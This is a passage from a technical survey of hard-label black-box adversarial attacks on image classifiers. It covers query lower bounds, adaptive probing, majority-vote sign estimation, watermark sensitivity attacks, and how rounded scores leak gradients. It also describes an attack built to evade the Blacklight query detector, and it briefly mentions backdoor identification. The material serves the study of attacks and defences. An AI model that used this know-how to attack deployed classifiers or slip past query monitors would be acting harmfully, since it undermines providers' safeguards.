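We can derive the minimum number of labels by counting. There are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of n binary labels, and each leads to one gradient estimate, so the attack can produce at most 2ⁿ different estimates. An estimate has a cosine similarity of at least c to the true direction only if that direction lies in a cap around the estimate. In d dimensions, the cap covers at most ½(1 − c²)^((d−1)/2) of the sphere of all directions.

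Suppose that all directions are equally likely beforehand and that the attack has to reach similarity c at least half the time. The 2ⁿ caps must then cover at least half the sphere, which requires

n ≥ ((d − 1)/2) · log₂(1/(1 − c²)).

Rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe something to a given accuracy, leads to essentially the same limit for the average similarity. If the attacker scales the estimate to length c, its expected squared distance from the true unit vector is 1 − c². *TurboQuant* (2025), a paper on vector compression, applies a bound by Claude Shannon to this squared distance for a random point on a sphere. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) corrects that calculation, in which the entropy term is not finite because a sphere has no volume in the space around it. The corrected version uses d − 1 coordinates because, as *Lossy Compression of General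 Random Variables* (2021) explains, a sphere looks from close up like a flat space with one dimension fewer. For images, the difference between d and d − 1 is negligible.

The table compares this minimum with what averaging needs on a flat boundary. All the figures come from the two formulas, not from experiments.

| Cosine similarity | Minimum | Averaging | Minimum for an ImageNet photograph | Averaging for an ImageNet photograph |
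|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007d | 0.016d | 1,090 | 2,390 |
| 0.5 | 0.21d | 0.52d | 31,200 | 78,800 |
| 0.9 | 1.2d | 6.7d | 180,000 | 1.0 million |
| 0.99 | 2.8d | 77d | 425,000 | 11.6 million |

At low accuracy, averaging needs only about 2.2 times the minimum number of queries (the ratio tends to π ln 2). Image attacks work in this range. On an ImageNet photograph, the roughly 700 labels in HopSkipJumpAttack's largest batch give an expected similarity of 0.054 to the true gradient, and no method could reliably exceed 0.080 with that many labels. A better algorithm could therefore save at most a little over half of the queries at this stage.

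The minimum number of queries holds for a boundary of any shape, probes of any length and an attacker with unlimited computing power. Random label errors can only raise it. A model that returns K different labels lowers it by a factor of up to log₂ K. With 1,000 classes, the minimum for a similarity of 0.1 would fall to about 110 queries if every query supplied its full ten bits.

The weak point of this count is its assumption that all gradient directions are equally likely. The gradients of real image classifiers have structure, and an attacker who knows some of that structure needs less information from the labels. The count still works if we replace the cap's share of the sphere with the highest probability of any cap of that size under the attacker's prior. This is how DPAttack can succeed on some images within five queries. Without prior knowledge, five labels could not reliably give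 a similarity above 0.007.

The attacker can improve on averaging over random directions by probing along d mutually perpendicular ones. Random directions overlap slightly, so their labels are partly redundant. With perpendicular directions, each label is an independent fair coin flip and carries a full bit about the gradient's direction. The signed sum of those d directions has an expected similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80, compared with 0.62 for d random directions. The limit for d labels is 0.87.

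### Why fixed probes stop being informative

After d perpendicular probes, any further probe must overlap with earlier ones because no perpendicular directions are left. The attacker can still get a full bit from it, but only by choosing it based on the answers so far.

The two-feature filter from the first section shows why. Its boundary normal could point anywhere on a circle, and each probe from a boundary point reveals on which side of a line through the centre the normal lies. If the attacker fixes ten evenly spaced probes in advance, their lines cut the circle into 20 arcs of 18 degrees. The ten labels identify the arc that contains the normal, which gives log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. If the attacker instead chooses each probe so that its line halves the remaining arc, ten labels narrow the normal to one of 1,024 arcs of 0.35 degrees and carry the full ten bits.

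In higher dimensions this is one-bit compressed sensing, the recovery of a vector from signs alone. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) applies it to gradients by checking whether a function is larger at a nearby point than at x and treating each answer as an approximate one-bit measurement of the gradient. A label gives the same kind of answer at a boundary point. The margin is zero there, so a probe's label shows whether the margin is larger at the probe.

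Jacques, Laska and colleagues (2011), in *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors*, distinguish the number of signs an engineer collects from the information those signs contain. If the unknown vector has K dimensions, M signs from fixed measurements carry at most

K log₂(2eM/K) bits, for M of at least 2K.

The possible measurement results fill only a K-dimensional slice of M-dimensional space, so most of the 2^M conceivable patterns of M signs cannot occur. For example, a plane through the centre of three-dimensional space passes through at most six of the eight octants, each of which corresponds to one sign pattern. For a gradient with d entries, the 77d labels that averaging needs for a similarity of 0.99 carry at most 8.7d bits. Even 1,000d labels carry at most 12.4d bits, or about 0.012 bits per label.

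Jacques and colleagues use this to show that the worst-case distance between the true unit vector and its reconstruction is at least K/(2eM + 2K^(3/2)), so for large M it cannot shrink faster than 1/M. Random measurements come within a logarithmic factor of that rate if the reconstructed vector agrees with every sign. Averaging does not guarantee such agreement, and its error shrinks only like 1/√M. The support vector version of Sign-OPT does seek agreement, so it should beat plain averaging, but only when the labels greatly outnumber the dimensions, and image attackers never collect that many labels.

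### Choosing each probe from the last answers

Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, show that the 1/M limit does not apply to adaptive measurements. They consider vectors with only s non-zero entries out of n, and define λ as the number of measurements divided by s log(n/s). With fixed measurements, the error is at least of order 1/λ, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the positions of the non-zero entries are known. With adaptive measurements, the error falls exponentially in λ.

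The method works in batches. The first batch gives a rough estimate of the vector. The engineer then shifts the thresholds of the next batch so that its signs depend on the difference between the vector and the estimate, reconstructs that difference, and adds it to the estimate. Each batch halves the error bound. No scheme could do fundamentally better, because reaching an accuracy of γ requires at least about s log₂(1/γ) bits.

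The three ways of using labels differ most when the error is already small. Halving the error then takes four times as many labels with averaging, and about twice as many with fixed probes and a reconstruction consistent with every label. With ideal adaptive probing, it takes about d additional labels, where d is the number of dimensions.

An attacker does not know the gradient's length, so they cannot shift thresholds as Baraniuk and colleagues do, but they can change the directions of the probes. If a probe is exactly perpendicular to the current gradient estimate, the estimate contributes nothing to the label, which then reveals the sign of the probe's inner product with the remaining error.

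These probes are also the most sensitive to curvature. If the remaining error is about a hundredth of the gradient's length, the margin changes a hundred times more slowly along a tilted probe than along an ordinary random one, so curvature can easily reverse the label. To compensate, the attacker has to make the probes about 100 times shorter and start about 10,000 times closer to the boundary. Starting closer takes only 13 or 14 more queries of binary search, but neither adjustment would be possible if the service rounds pixel values.

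Research on optimisation has produced explicit adaptive methods. An existing method needed on the order of n² log n comparisons to estimate the direction of a gradient with n entries to a fixed accuracy, according to *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (2024). *On quasi-convex smooth optimization problems by a comparison oracle* (2024) describes an algorithm that needs on the order of n log(n/δ) for an error of δ. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) gives an exact count:

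2n − 1 + (n − 1)⌈log₂(16√n/ξ)⌉.

The formula fits an adaptive method that uses d comparisons to find the sign of every gradient entry, d − 1 to find the largest entry, and then a binary search to find the ratio of each remaining entry to the largest. If ξ is the permitted distance between the estimated and true unit vectors, this method needs about 18d comparisons, or 2.7 million, to reach a similarity of 0.99 on an ImageNet photograph. Averaging needs 11.6 million, and the minimum is 425,000. For a similarity of 0.9, however, the adaptive method needs 16d comparisons and averaging only 6.7d. The two methods need the same number at a similarity of about 0.96, which is far above what attacks on large images reach.

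*First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) reports that any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons to find the gradient's direction to accuracy ε, whether the answers are exact or have an error rate safely below one half. The known algorithms need at most an extra d log d comparisons.

### When close comparisons are unreliable

Most attackers want a nearby adversarial example and use the gradient only to help find one. Sign-OPT, for instance, uses comparisons to minimise the distance to the boundary. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies how quickly any method can minimise a function from such comparisons. It considers strongly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have at least a fixed amount of curvature everywhere.

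In their model, a comparison of f(x) with f(y) gives the correct answer with a probability of at least

½ + min{δ₀, μ|f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1)}.

If κ is 1, the probability that a comparison is correct exceeds 1/2 by at least a fixed amount, however close the two values are. If κ is greater than 1, that probability approaches 1/2 as the values get closer. Comparing two measurements that each have Gaussian noise corresponds to κ = 2.

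| | After T comparisons in n dimensions, no method can guarantee an error below the order of | The algorithm of Jamieson and colleagues guarantees an error of about |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | exp(−c₂T/n) | exp(−c₂√(T/n)) |
| κ = 2 | √(n/T) | n√(n/T) |

The error is the gap between the function's value at the final estimate and its minimum. The constant c₂ differs from place to place, and the right-hand column omits logarithmic factors. The algorithm picks a random coordinate and searches along it by repeatedly narrowing the range, as in a binary search. It repeats each comparison until the answer is reliable. That takes a limited number of repetitions when κ = 1. When κ = 2, the number grows as the search approaches the minimum, and halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

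The proof of the lower bound for κ = 1 also relies on counting. Jamieson and colleagues place ℓⁿ possible minima on a grid, so identifying the right one takes n log₂ ℓ bits, and each noisy answer supplies at most a fixed amount of information. Their bound becomes trivial as the answers become perfectly reliable, because its limit on information per answer grows without bound. Counting the 2^T possible answer sequences covers that case.

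For κ = 2, they find that numerical measurements with Gaussian noise are subject to the same √(n/T) limit as comparisons. So when the noise is large compared with the differences that matter, returning only comparisons instead of numbers does not change how the error shrinks with T. The lower bounds also apply to any larger class of functions that contains these bowls. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the bowls, so it may not hold for the distance to a neural network's boundary, which can have many local minima.

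### The cost of attacking a whole model

An attacker might want to know much more than a direction at one boundary point. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker who wants to fool a model on inputs in general. The attacker makes at most q yes-or-no queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and then commits to a rule that moves every possible input by at most ε. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half the error rate that an attacker with full knowledge of the model could cause. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds on at least 99% of training sets.

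The attacker in this definition has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm. The attacker does not know which random examples the model learned from, or any random choices made during training. If training involved no random choices, an attacker who also knew the training set could reconstruct the model without any queries.

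Let P_max be the highest probability, over random training sets, that any single fixed rule would succeed. If the attacker may fail with probability κ (unrelated to the κ above), Głuch and Urbanke prove that

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P_max).

If the best fixed rule works for one training set in 2¹⁰⁰, for example, the attacker needs about 100 queries.

The proof represents the attack as a tree. Each branching point is a query with two possible answers, and each end point holds the rule that the attacker adopts after those answers. One rule can succeed on at most a share P_max of the training sets, so an attack that succeeds on a share 1 − κ needs at least (1 − κ)/P_max end points. An attack that makes q queries has at most 2^q end points. Głuch and Urbanke express this step in terms of entropy. They treat the successful end point as a random variable, and identifying it takes at least as many yes-or-no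 questions as its entropy in bits. The same count gives the minimum number of labels needed to estimate a direction, with a gradient estimate at each end point and the cap's share of the sphere in place of P_max.

The theorem implies that a model is harder to attack in this sense when its boundary depends strongly on the particular training examples. Głuch and Urbanke call such boundaries high-entropy.

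### Nearest neighbours and quadratic networks

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke study one on data from two parallel line segments of length m, a distance z apart. Each segment holds one class, with about one training example per unit of length. The classifier makes mistakes where a segment has a wide gap between examples, because the nearest example may then be on the other segment. An attacker who can move inputs by z/10 can exploit only gaps of at least about 1.8z. The attacker learns almost nothing from queries in one place about gaps farther along, so they must search the whole length, and the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to m.

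A linear classifier trained on the same data would have a straight boundary. The attacker could find two points on it by binary search and draw the line through them, so the number of queries would not depend on m.

The other case is a neural network that squares the values in its hidden layer. The two classes lie on concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions, and the network's boundary is an ellipsoid. In earlier experiments with d = 500, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet moving inputs by about 0.18 could make it misclassify half of them.

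Głuch and Urbanke argue that attacking this network takes at least on the order of d queries, but they prove this only for a simplified model in which the errors form a single cap that covers 1% of a sphere and points in a random direction. The attacker has to find that direction, so it makes sense that the number of queries needed is proportional to d, and they prove that this many is also enough. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They expect around d² queries to be enough, since it takes about d² numbers to describe an ellipsoid.

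Both proofs require more of the attacker than the definition does. The attacker must cause a share 1 − λ of the maximum possible error, where λ is a positive number that the theorems do not specify, while the definition requires only half. Causing half the maximum error might take fewer queries.

Another theorem relates the number of queries an attacker needs to the model's accuracy. Let δ be the model's ordinary error rate and η the error rate that a fully informed attacker could cause. If the trained model has a probability of at most Cδ of misclassifying any given input within reach of the data, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With the figures from the experiments, including an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, this lower bound is only 64 queries, even if we assume C = 1, which favours the defender.

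Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that works with any classifier. It adds randomness to the boundary and at most doubles the error rate. If the classes are a distance ε apart, it withstands about k queries from an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε/(k√d). For an ImageNet photograph and 100 queries, that limit is about 1/39,000 of the distance between the classes, ignoring a constant factor, so the guarantee would not cover the changes that real attacks make.

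### Why a single input remains exposed

None of these results limits an attack on a single input, because the definition requires a rule that works across the whole distribution, and the attacker has to stop querying before applying it. This fits attacks that use a substitute network, but someone who wants to get one photograph past a filter can keep sending queries about that photograph until the attack works.

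For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the number of queries needed to attack one input does not grow with m, although the number for the whole model does. Only the few training examples near an input determine whether a small move can change its label, so the attacker can ignore the rest of the segment. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that the number of queries needed to attack a given point is a separate question.

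The minimum for estimating a direction applies at a single input only if the attacker needs an accurate gradient there. An attacker may need much less information to find an adversarial example. If half of all small changes to an image would alter its label, an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient would need only two random attempts on average.

### Later lower bounds

Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to other targets. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses mutual information to bound how many queries an attack on a language model needs. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) studies how many queries it takes to identify a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger.

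Part of the backdoor paper repeats the tree argument. If there are 2ⁿ candidate models and each query has two possible answers, q queries can distinguish at most 2^q of them, so the attacker needs at least n queries. For one family of backdoors, about n queries are enough. In another, each query tests a single candidate trigger and a negative answer rules out only that one, so identifying the trigger among H candidates takes H − 1 queries in the worst case. With 1,024 candidates, the tree argument gives a minimum of 10 queries, but the attacker may need 1,023.

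Hard labels can behave the same way. If a model misclassifies inputs only in one tiny region far from any boundary the attacker has found, nearly every query returns the expected label and rules out only a small part of the input space. A lower bound calculated by assuming that each label carries a full bit is still valid, but it is far below the number of queries the attacker needs.

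## How does detection theory measure what labels reveal?

Detection theory is the branch of statistics about choosing between competing explanations of noisy data. Its error rates measure how far an attacker can trust a particular conclusion, such as whether brightening a certain pixel raises the margin. A minimum number of bits does not measure this, because it applies to the gradient as a whole.

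### Testing one component of the gradient

Detection theory treats the sign of a gradient component as a choice between two hypotheses, positive and negative. The attacker probes around a boundary point, tallies the evidence from the labels, and decides "positive" if the tally exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is deciding "positive" when the component is negative, and a miss is the reverse. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of positive components that the attacker correctly identifies against the false-alarm rate, for every threshold.

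The separation d′ (unrelated to the number of dimensions, d) is the difference between the tally's averages under the two hypotheses, divided by the tally's standard deviation. If the tally is roughly normally distributed, d′ determines the whole ROC curve. At a d′ of 0, the attacker can only guess. At 3.29, a threshold halfway between the two averages gives a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 5% each.

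Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two hypotheses. The smallest sum of false-alarm and miss rates that any test can achieve is 1 minus this distance. If the error rate after n labels shrinks roughly like exp(−Cn), the error exponent is C.

### A worked example with 3,072 components

The figures in this example come from a calculation, not a published experiment. Suppose the gradient for a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 components of equal size, each as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose also that the boundary is flat and the attacker starts exactly on it. The probes are Gaussian, meaning each component is an independent draw from a normal distribution.

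Every label casts a vote on the chosen component. If the model returns the outcome the attacker wants, the vote is for the sign of the probe's own entry at that position, and otherwise for the opposite sign. The vote is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(1/√d)/π ≈ 0.506.

Here 1/√d is the correlation between the probe's entry, taken with the right sign, and the probe's total movement towards the desired side. The vote is barely more accurate than a coin toss because the other 3,071 components also affect the label, and their combined effect is usually larger than that of the chosen one.

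In a simple majority vote over n labels, d′ is 0.0230√n, so the attacker needs about 20,500 labels to get the sign right 95% of the time. Larger probe entries have more influence on the label, so weighting each vote by the size of its entry raises d′ to 0.0288√n and reduces the number of labels needed to about 13,000.

| Wrong signs | d′ | Total variation distance | Labels needed, simple majority | Labels needed, weighted vote |
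|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.35 | 0.50 | 3,400 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 3.29 | 0.90 | 20,500 | 13,100 |
| 1% | 4.65 | 0.98 | 41,000 | 26,100 |
| 0.1% | 6.18 | 0.998 | 72,400 | 46,100 |

The total variation distances in the table are for the tally after all the labels. For a single label, the distance is only 0.0115 with either method, because weighting one vote cannot change its direction. The error exponent is about 0.000066 for the simple majority and 0.000104 for the weighted vote. Once errors are rare, each further tenfold reduction in the error rate therefore takes about 35,000 labels with the simple majority and 22,000 with the weighted vote.

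Weighting is also close to the best an attacker can do when judging each component separately. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, for any given false-alarm rate, the test with the fewest misses is based on the ratio of the data's likelihoods under the two hypotheses. In this example, the logarithm of that ratio for a single label is almost exactly proportional to the probe's entry, which is the weight the attacker uses.

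### One set of labels for every component

Each label carries information about all 3,072 components, so the attacker can use the same 13,000 labels to estimate every sign. About 95% of the signs will be right, leaving about 154 wrong. Getting every sign right with 95% probability takes about 83,000 labels. Testing the components one after another with fresh Gaussian probes would take 40 million labels, even at an error rate of 5%.

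Tests also let the attacker choose which conclusions to act on. With 700 labels, about the size of HopSkipJumpAttack's largest batch, d′ is 0.76 and the attacker gets 35% of the signs wrong. But the attacker can raise the threshold for calling a component positive until only 1% of negative components cause a false alarm, and set an equally strict threshold for calling one negative. This selects about 210 components, and about 85% of their signs are right. Neither a count of bits nor a cosine similarity would identify these components.

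Counting bits also underestimates how many labels the test needs. In the example, a label carries a full bit about the gradient as a whole but only about 0.00015 bits about the sign of any one component. Knowing that sign with 95% reliability requires 0.71 bits, so dividing by the information per label gives a minimum of about 4,800 labels. The weighted vote needs 13,000 because each new label tends to add less information as the attacker grows more certain of the sign.

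Each label carries about 0.46 bits of information about the individual signs, summed over all the components. The other 0.54 bits are about relationships between the signs. Averaging loses this information because it takes a separate vote on each sign, so at low accuracy it needs about 2.2 times the minimum number of labels.

An attacker who wanted the sign of only one gradient component could step along that component from a flat boundary, instead of using Gaussian probes, and learn the sign from a single label. 3,072 such steps would reveal every sign. Gaussian probes need the 13,000 labels because all the other components interfere. Their advantage is that their accuracy on a flat boundary does not depend on the gradient's direction. If a few large components dominate the gradient, most single-component probes find the sign of a negligible component.

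### The majority vote in Sign-OPT's proof

Research on gradient estimation rarely reports such error rates. Chen and colleagues evaluate HopSkipJumpAttack by cosine similarity and distance from the original image, and the experiments on RayS and ADBA measure successes and queries. The appendix to *Sign-OPT* contains a majority-vote argument, but only as a step in its convergence proof.

For each component, let r be the size of the true gradient component divided by the standard deviation of a single numerical estimate of it. If r is small, the proof limits the chance that one vote is wrong to ½ − r/(2√3). It then treats Q votes as Q tosses of a slightly biased coin and limits the chance that the majority is wrong to

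1/(r√Q).

In the example above, r is about 1/√d, or 0.018. The limit for one vote is 0.4948, very close to the exact value of 0.4943. The limit for the majority is far less accurate because it falls only as 1/√Q, while the true error eventually falls exponentially. It reaches 5% only at 1.2 million labels, about 60 times as many as the exact calculation gives. At the 200 labels per gradient estimate used in the *Sign-OPT* experiments, the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, although a weighted vote in the example would already get 58% of the signs right.

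The proof also wrongly treats Sign-OPT's weighted vote as equivalent to a simple majority. Sign-OPT adds up whole probe vectors, so it weights each vote by the size of the probe's entry. The proof assumes that this size doesn't affect a vote's chance of being wrong, but in the example a vote is right 51.4% of the time when the entry is 2 standard deviations and 50.07% when it is 0.1. The mistake is harmless here because weighting improves the vote. If the error rate were constant, the random weights would only add noise, and the attacker would need 57% more labels than with a simple majority.

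### Watermark detectors had the same problem

Engineers studied leakage from yes-or-no answers in the 1990s as part of work on copyright protection. A simple digital watermark is a secret pattern of small changes added to an image. The detector multiplies each image value by the matching pattern value, adds up the products and reports a watermark if the sum exceeds a threshold. The gradient of that sum with respect to the image is the secret pattern, so anyone who estimates the boundary normal obtains the watermark, except for its overall strength, and can remove it or forge it on other images.

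In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) found that when attackers can query a detector freely, each experiment reveals up to one bit about the watermark. The same limit applies to a binary label from a classifier. They also proposed a method to reduce the leakage by orders of magnitude. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) used the law of large numbers to prove that an early attack by Kalker and colleagues converges. The same law makes a majority vote reliable even if each vote carries almost no information, because the errors average out.

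Comesaña and colleagues later developed the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which performs gradient descent using only the detector's binary answers. Quiring, Arp and Rieck explain in *Fraternal Twins* (2017) that the attack needs no prior knowledge of the detector's decision function. It is guaranteed to find the smallest change that flips the detector's answer only if the boundary is convex, but it also worked well on some detectors with more complicated boundaries.

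### Reliability against secrecy

In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin want a measure of leakage that does not depend on any particular attack. They measure the detector's reliability by the error exponent of its test, where a false alarm is finding a watermark in an unmarked image and a miss is overlooking a real one. They measure leakage by Fisher information, which is how sharply the attacker's observations respond to a small change in the unknown quantity. If the attacker takes ρ measurements of each watermark component and each measurement carries Fisher information J, then for large ρ the variance of the attacker's estimate is at least about 1/(ρJ).

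The attacker uses several yes-or-no labels in a binary search to measure the detector's internal sum for a chosen test signal, until noise and limited numerical precision prevent further improvement. El Choubassi and Moulin then set up a game in which the designer publishes a detector that meets a minimum error exponent, and the attacker, who knows everything except the watermark, responds with the most informative test signals.

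The example uses image data with many values near zero and a few large ones. A shape parameter μ describes that distribution, and its true value is 0.6. The designer may deliberately build the detector for a different value of μ.

| Value of μ assumed by the detector | Detector's error exponent | Fisher information per measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.00699 | 3,183 |
| 0.68 | 0.00693 | 1,204 |
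| 0.8 | 0.00658 | 412 |

Building the detector for a μ of 0.8 lowers its error exponent by about 6%, so it needs about 6% more image data for the same guaranteed error rate. But the attacker then needs nearly eight times as many measurements for the same accuracy. The correctly matched detector reveals more because its sum changes more steeply for values near zero, where the attacker's test signals are most informative. The absolute figures, unlike the ratios, depend on the noise that El Choubassi and Moulin assume in the attacker's measurements.

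They also compare test signals that have one non-zero value with signals in which every value is random. The random signals never give a smaller error, because the other watermark components interfere with each measurement. Gaussian probes of a classifier have the same disadvantage when the attacker wants one particular sign.

These results assume that the attacker can change each value of the signal by any amount. A public detector of watermarked AI text also returns only yes or no, but the attacker cannot change a word by 1%, so the figures do not apply to text.

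### Borrowing defences in both directions

Quiring and colleagues pointed out that researchers on watermarks and on classifiers had been solving the same problem separately. In both fields, an attacker who gets yes-or-no answers looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary. Estimating a watermark corresponds to extracting a model. Their March 2017 preprint, which appeared some months before the Boundary Attack, described an attack that already used binary answers for gradient descent.

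Quiring and colleagues tested whether a defence designed for classifiers could protect a watermark detector. The defended detector returned its normal output only if an image resembled plausible variations of the original, such as compressed or brightened copies. Otherwise, it returned a random output. They ran the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack on 50 greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels. With a suitable limit on an image's distance from its three nearest plausible variations, the watermark was still detectable in the attack's final images, and their visual quality had dropped substantially.

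Setting the limit again risks two kinds of error. A looser limit let the attack's queries through, and the attack removed the watermark while keeping the image quality high. A tighter limit risks rejecting legitimate images with unexpected edits, and gives the attacker a second boundary to exploit. The test also used an existing attack that didn't account for the defence, so it doesn't show how well the detector would resist an attacker who submitted only plausible images.

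Watermark researchers had also developed detectors that monitor the sequence of queries. An attacker has to make unusually many queries near the boundary, so the defender can test whether a user is attacking. In 2017, Quiring and colleagues found no such defence for classifiers and proposed one against model extraction.

Blacklight, a more recent defence for classifiers, looks for queries that resemble one another. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, tested it on an ImageNet network, where it detected every existing attack in their comparison on at least 99.9% of images. It detected HopSkipJumpAttack after about seven queries on average.

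### What a certifiable attack certifies

Hong and colleagues designed their own attack to avoid this kind of detection and provide a statistical guarantee. It looks for a cloud of noisy images that fool the model, instead of a single image. The attacker chooses an image as the cloud's centre and sends the model a batch of copies, each with fresh random noise. The attacker then uses the number of misclassified copies to calculate a lower confidence limit on the share of all such copies that would fool the model.

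In the main comparisons, each batch contains 50 copies, and the attacker requires 99.9% confidence that the true success rate is at least 10%. At least 14 of the 50 copies must then fool the model, since a smaller number could too easily occur by chance if the true rate were below 10%.

The next step is to move the centre closer to the original image without losing the guarantee, and here the proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose someone receives a noisy copy and has to decide whether it came from the old centre or the new one. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a move of length m, the separation d′ is m/σ. The model's labels amount to one possible test of these two hypotheses, so they cannot distinguish the two clouds better than the best test can. If at least a share a of the copies around the old centre fool the model, the share around the new one is at least

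Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the move.

If all 50 copies fool the model, the guaranteed share is 87%. With a σ of 0.025, the attacker can then move the centre by up to 0.060 and still guarantee a share of 10%. This step is short compared with the noise, which displaces a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 1.4.

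The certificate therefore gives a lower bound on the share of new noisy copies that will fool the model, before the attacker has sent any of them. It does not guarantee that any particular copy will work, and it does not measure the accuracy of a gradient estimate.

The confidence level also applies only to a single batch, because Hong and colleagues calculate it separately for each certification. The attack may try up to 85 centres before one passes. If each test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly approving a centre, the chance of at least one wrong approval during the search could reach about 8%.

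Stronger guarantees require more noise and more queries. On CIFAR-10, with a σ of 0.25 and a required success rate of 90%, the attack found a certified cloud for 91% of the test images. It needed an average of 14 batches, each of 500 or 1,000 queries. The noisy images were an average distance of 13 from the originals, and noise of that size is easily visible in such small pictures.

Blacklight detected none of the attack's queries on ImageNet, where the attack used less noise and guaranteed only a 10% success rate. One version reduced the model's accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4% with an average of 148 queries, at a distance of 13.7 from the original image, but it chose its starting direction with a separate network trained on ImageNet. A version that started from random images and used only the target's labels reduced accuracy to zero, but needed 603 queries and ended at a distance of 33.1.

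## How much less leaks when answers are coarser or noisier?

Most of the attacks so far use one label per query and assume the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A provider can return more than a label, such as a ranking of the classes or their scores, or deliberately randomize its answers. These choices affect how quickly an attacker can estimate the gradient, and some let the attacker learn its length as well as its direction.

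### From a label to an exact score

Output resolution is the number of distinct answers a model can return to one query. The table compares five levels for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

| Answer to one query | Most bits it can carry | Where a tiny probe can change it | Can it reveal a gradient's length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | On the boundary of one class | No |
| Top label | 10 | Where the two highest scores are equal | No |
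| Ranking of all classes | 8,529 | Where any two scores are equal | No |
| Top label, with its probability to two decimals | 16.6 | Also where the probability crosses a rounding threshold | Yes |
| All probabilities, at 32 bits each | 32,000 | Everywhere | Yes |

Where the answer can change matters more to an attacker than how many bits it can carry. The top label seldom changes near an ordinary photograph, but a ranking of all 1,000 classes often does. The ranking changes at every surface where two classes have equal scores, and because there are 499,500 pairs of classes, many of these surfaces pass close to the photograph. At each one, the attacker can average signed directions, as HopSkipJumpAttack does, to estimate the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The length of the gradient stays hidden, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive function leaves the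 ranking unchanged. An attacker who wants the model to return class t can start with the class just above t and work up the ranking.

If the margin is linear near an input with d values, an attacker who sees exact scores can compute the margin's full gradient from d + 1 of them, without finding the boundary or averaging. The attacker queries the input itself, then changes one value at a time by a small amount δ and divides each change in the margin by δ. The four-value input from the RayS example has a margin of −0.6 and a gradient of (3, −1, −2, 4). Steps of 0.01 give margins of −0.57, −0.61, −0.62 and −0.56, and the differences yield all four gradient entries, including their sizes. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) points out that steps along any d linearly independent directions would also work.

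### Why rounding hides so little

If a provider rounds the scores to hide the gradient, tiny probes around a typical photograph all return the same score and give no information. But the rounded score jumps at every rounding threshold, and the inputs where it jumps form a surface. The attacker can find a point on that surface by binary search and probe around it as if it were a decision boundary. Each probe can then give up to one bit, and the normal to the surface is the direction of the score's gradient. A probability rounded to two decimals has 100 thresholds, from 0.005 to 0.995, so each class can have up to 100 such surfaces.

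An attacker can also find the gradient's length, which labels never reveal, by dividing the gap between two neighbouring thresholds by the distance between their surfaces. Suppose the two-feature filter from the first section returned its margin, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, rounded to a whole number. The thresholds would be 1 apart and the answer would change along parallel lines 0.2 apart, so the gradient's length is 1/0.2 = 5. A single query could also distinguish this filter from its distorted copy, which returns the same labels everywhere. At (1, 2), the filter would return 6 and the copy would return 2.

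Rounding hides more when the model is very confident. In a two-class model that computes its probability as 1/(1 + exp(−S)), where S is the margin, every margin above 5.3 rounds to 1.00. If the margin falls steadily, an attacker who starts from a photograph with a margin of 20 has to go nearly three-quarters of the way to the decision boundary before the rounded score changes. The attacker then crosses 50 rounding surfaces before reaching the boundary.

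### What an exact score is worth

One exact score does not replace 32 binary labels for an attacker estimating the gradient's direction, even though the score can carry 32 bits and a label only one. Suppose the attacker starts on a flat boundary and gets exact margins for n perpendicular probes. These margins determine the gradient's components along those n directions but not along the other d − n. If all gradient directions are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate has a cosine similarity of about √(n/d) to the true gradient, so reaching a similarity of c takes about c²d scores. The table compares this with averaging labels on an ImageNet photograph. Its figures are calculated from the two formulas, not measured in experiments.

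| Cosine similarity | Exact scores | Averaged labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,510 | 2,390 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 37,600 | 78,800 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 122,000 | 1.0 million | 8.3 |
| 0.99 | 148,000 | 11.6 million | 79 |

Image attacks work at similarities of 0.1 or less, where returning only a label instead of the score raises the number of queries needed by a factor of only about π/2. Most of the score's extra bits describe the exact slope along one direction, and the attacker still knows nothing about the many thousands of untried directions.

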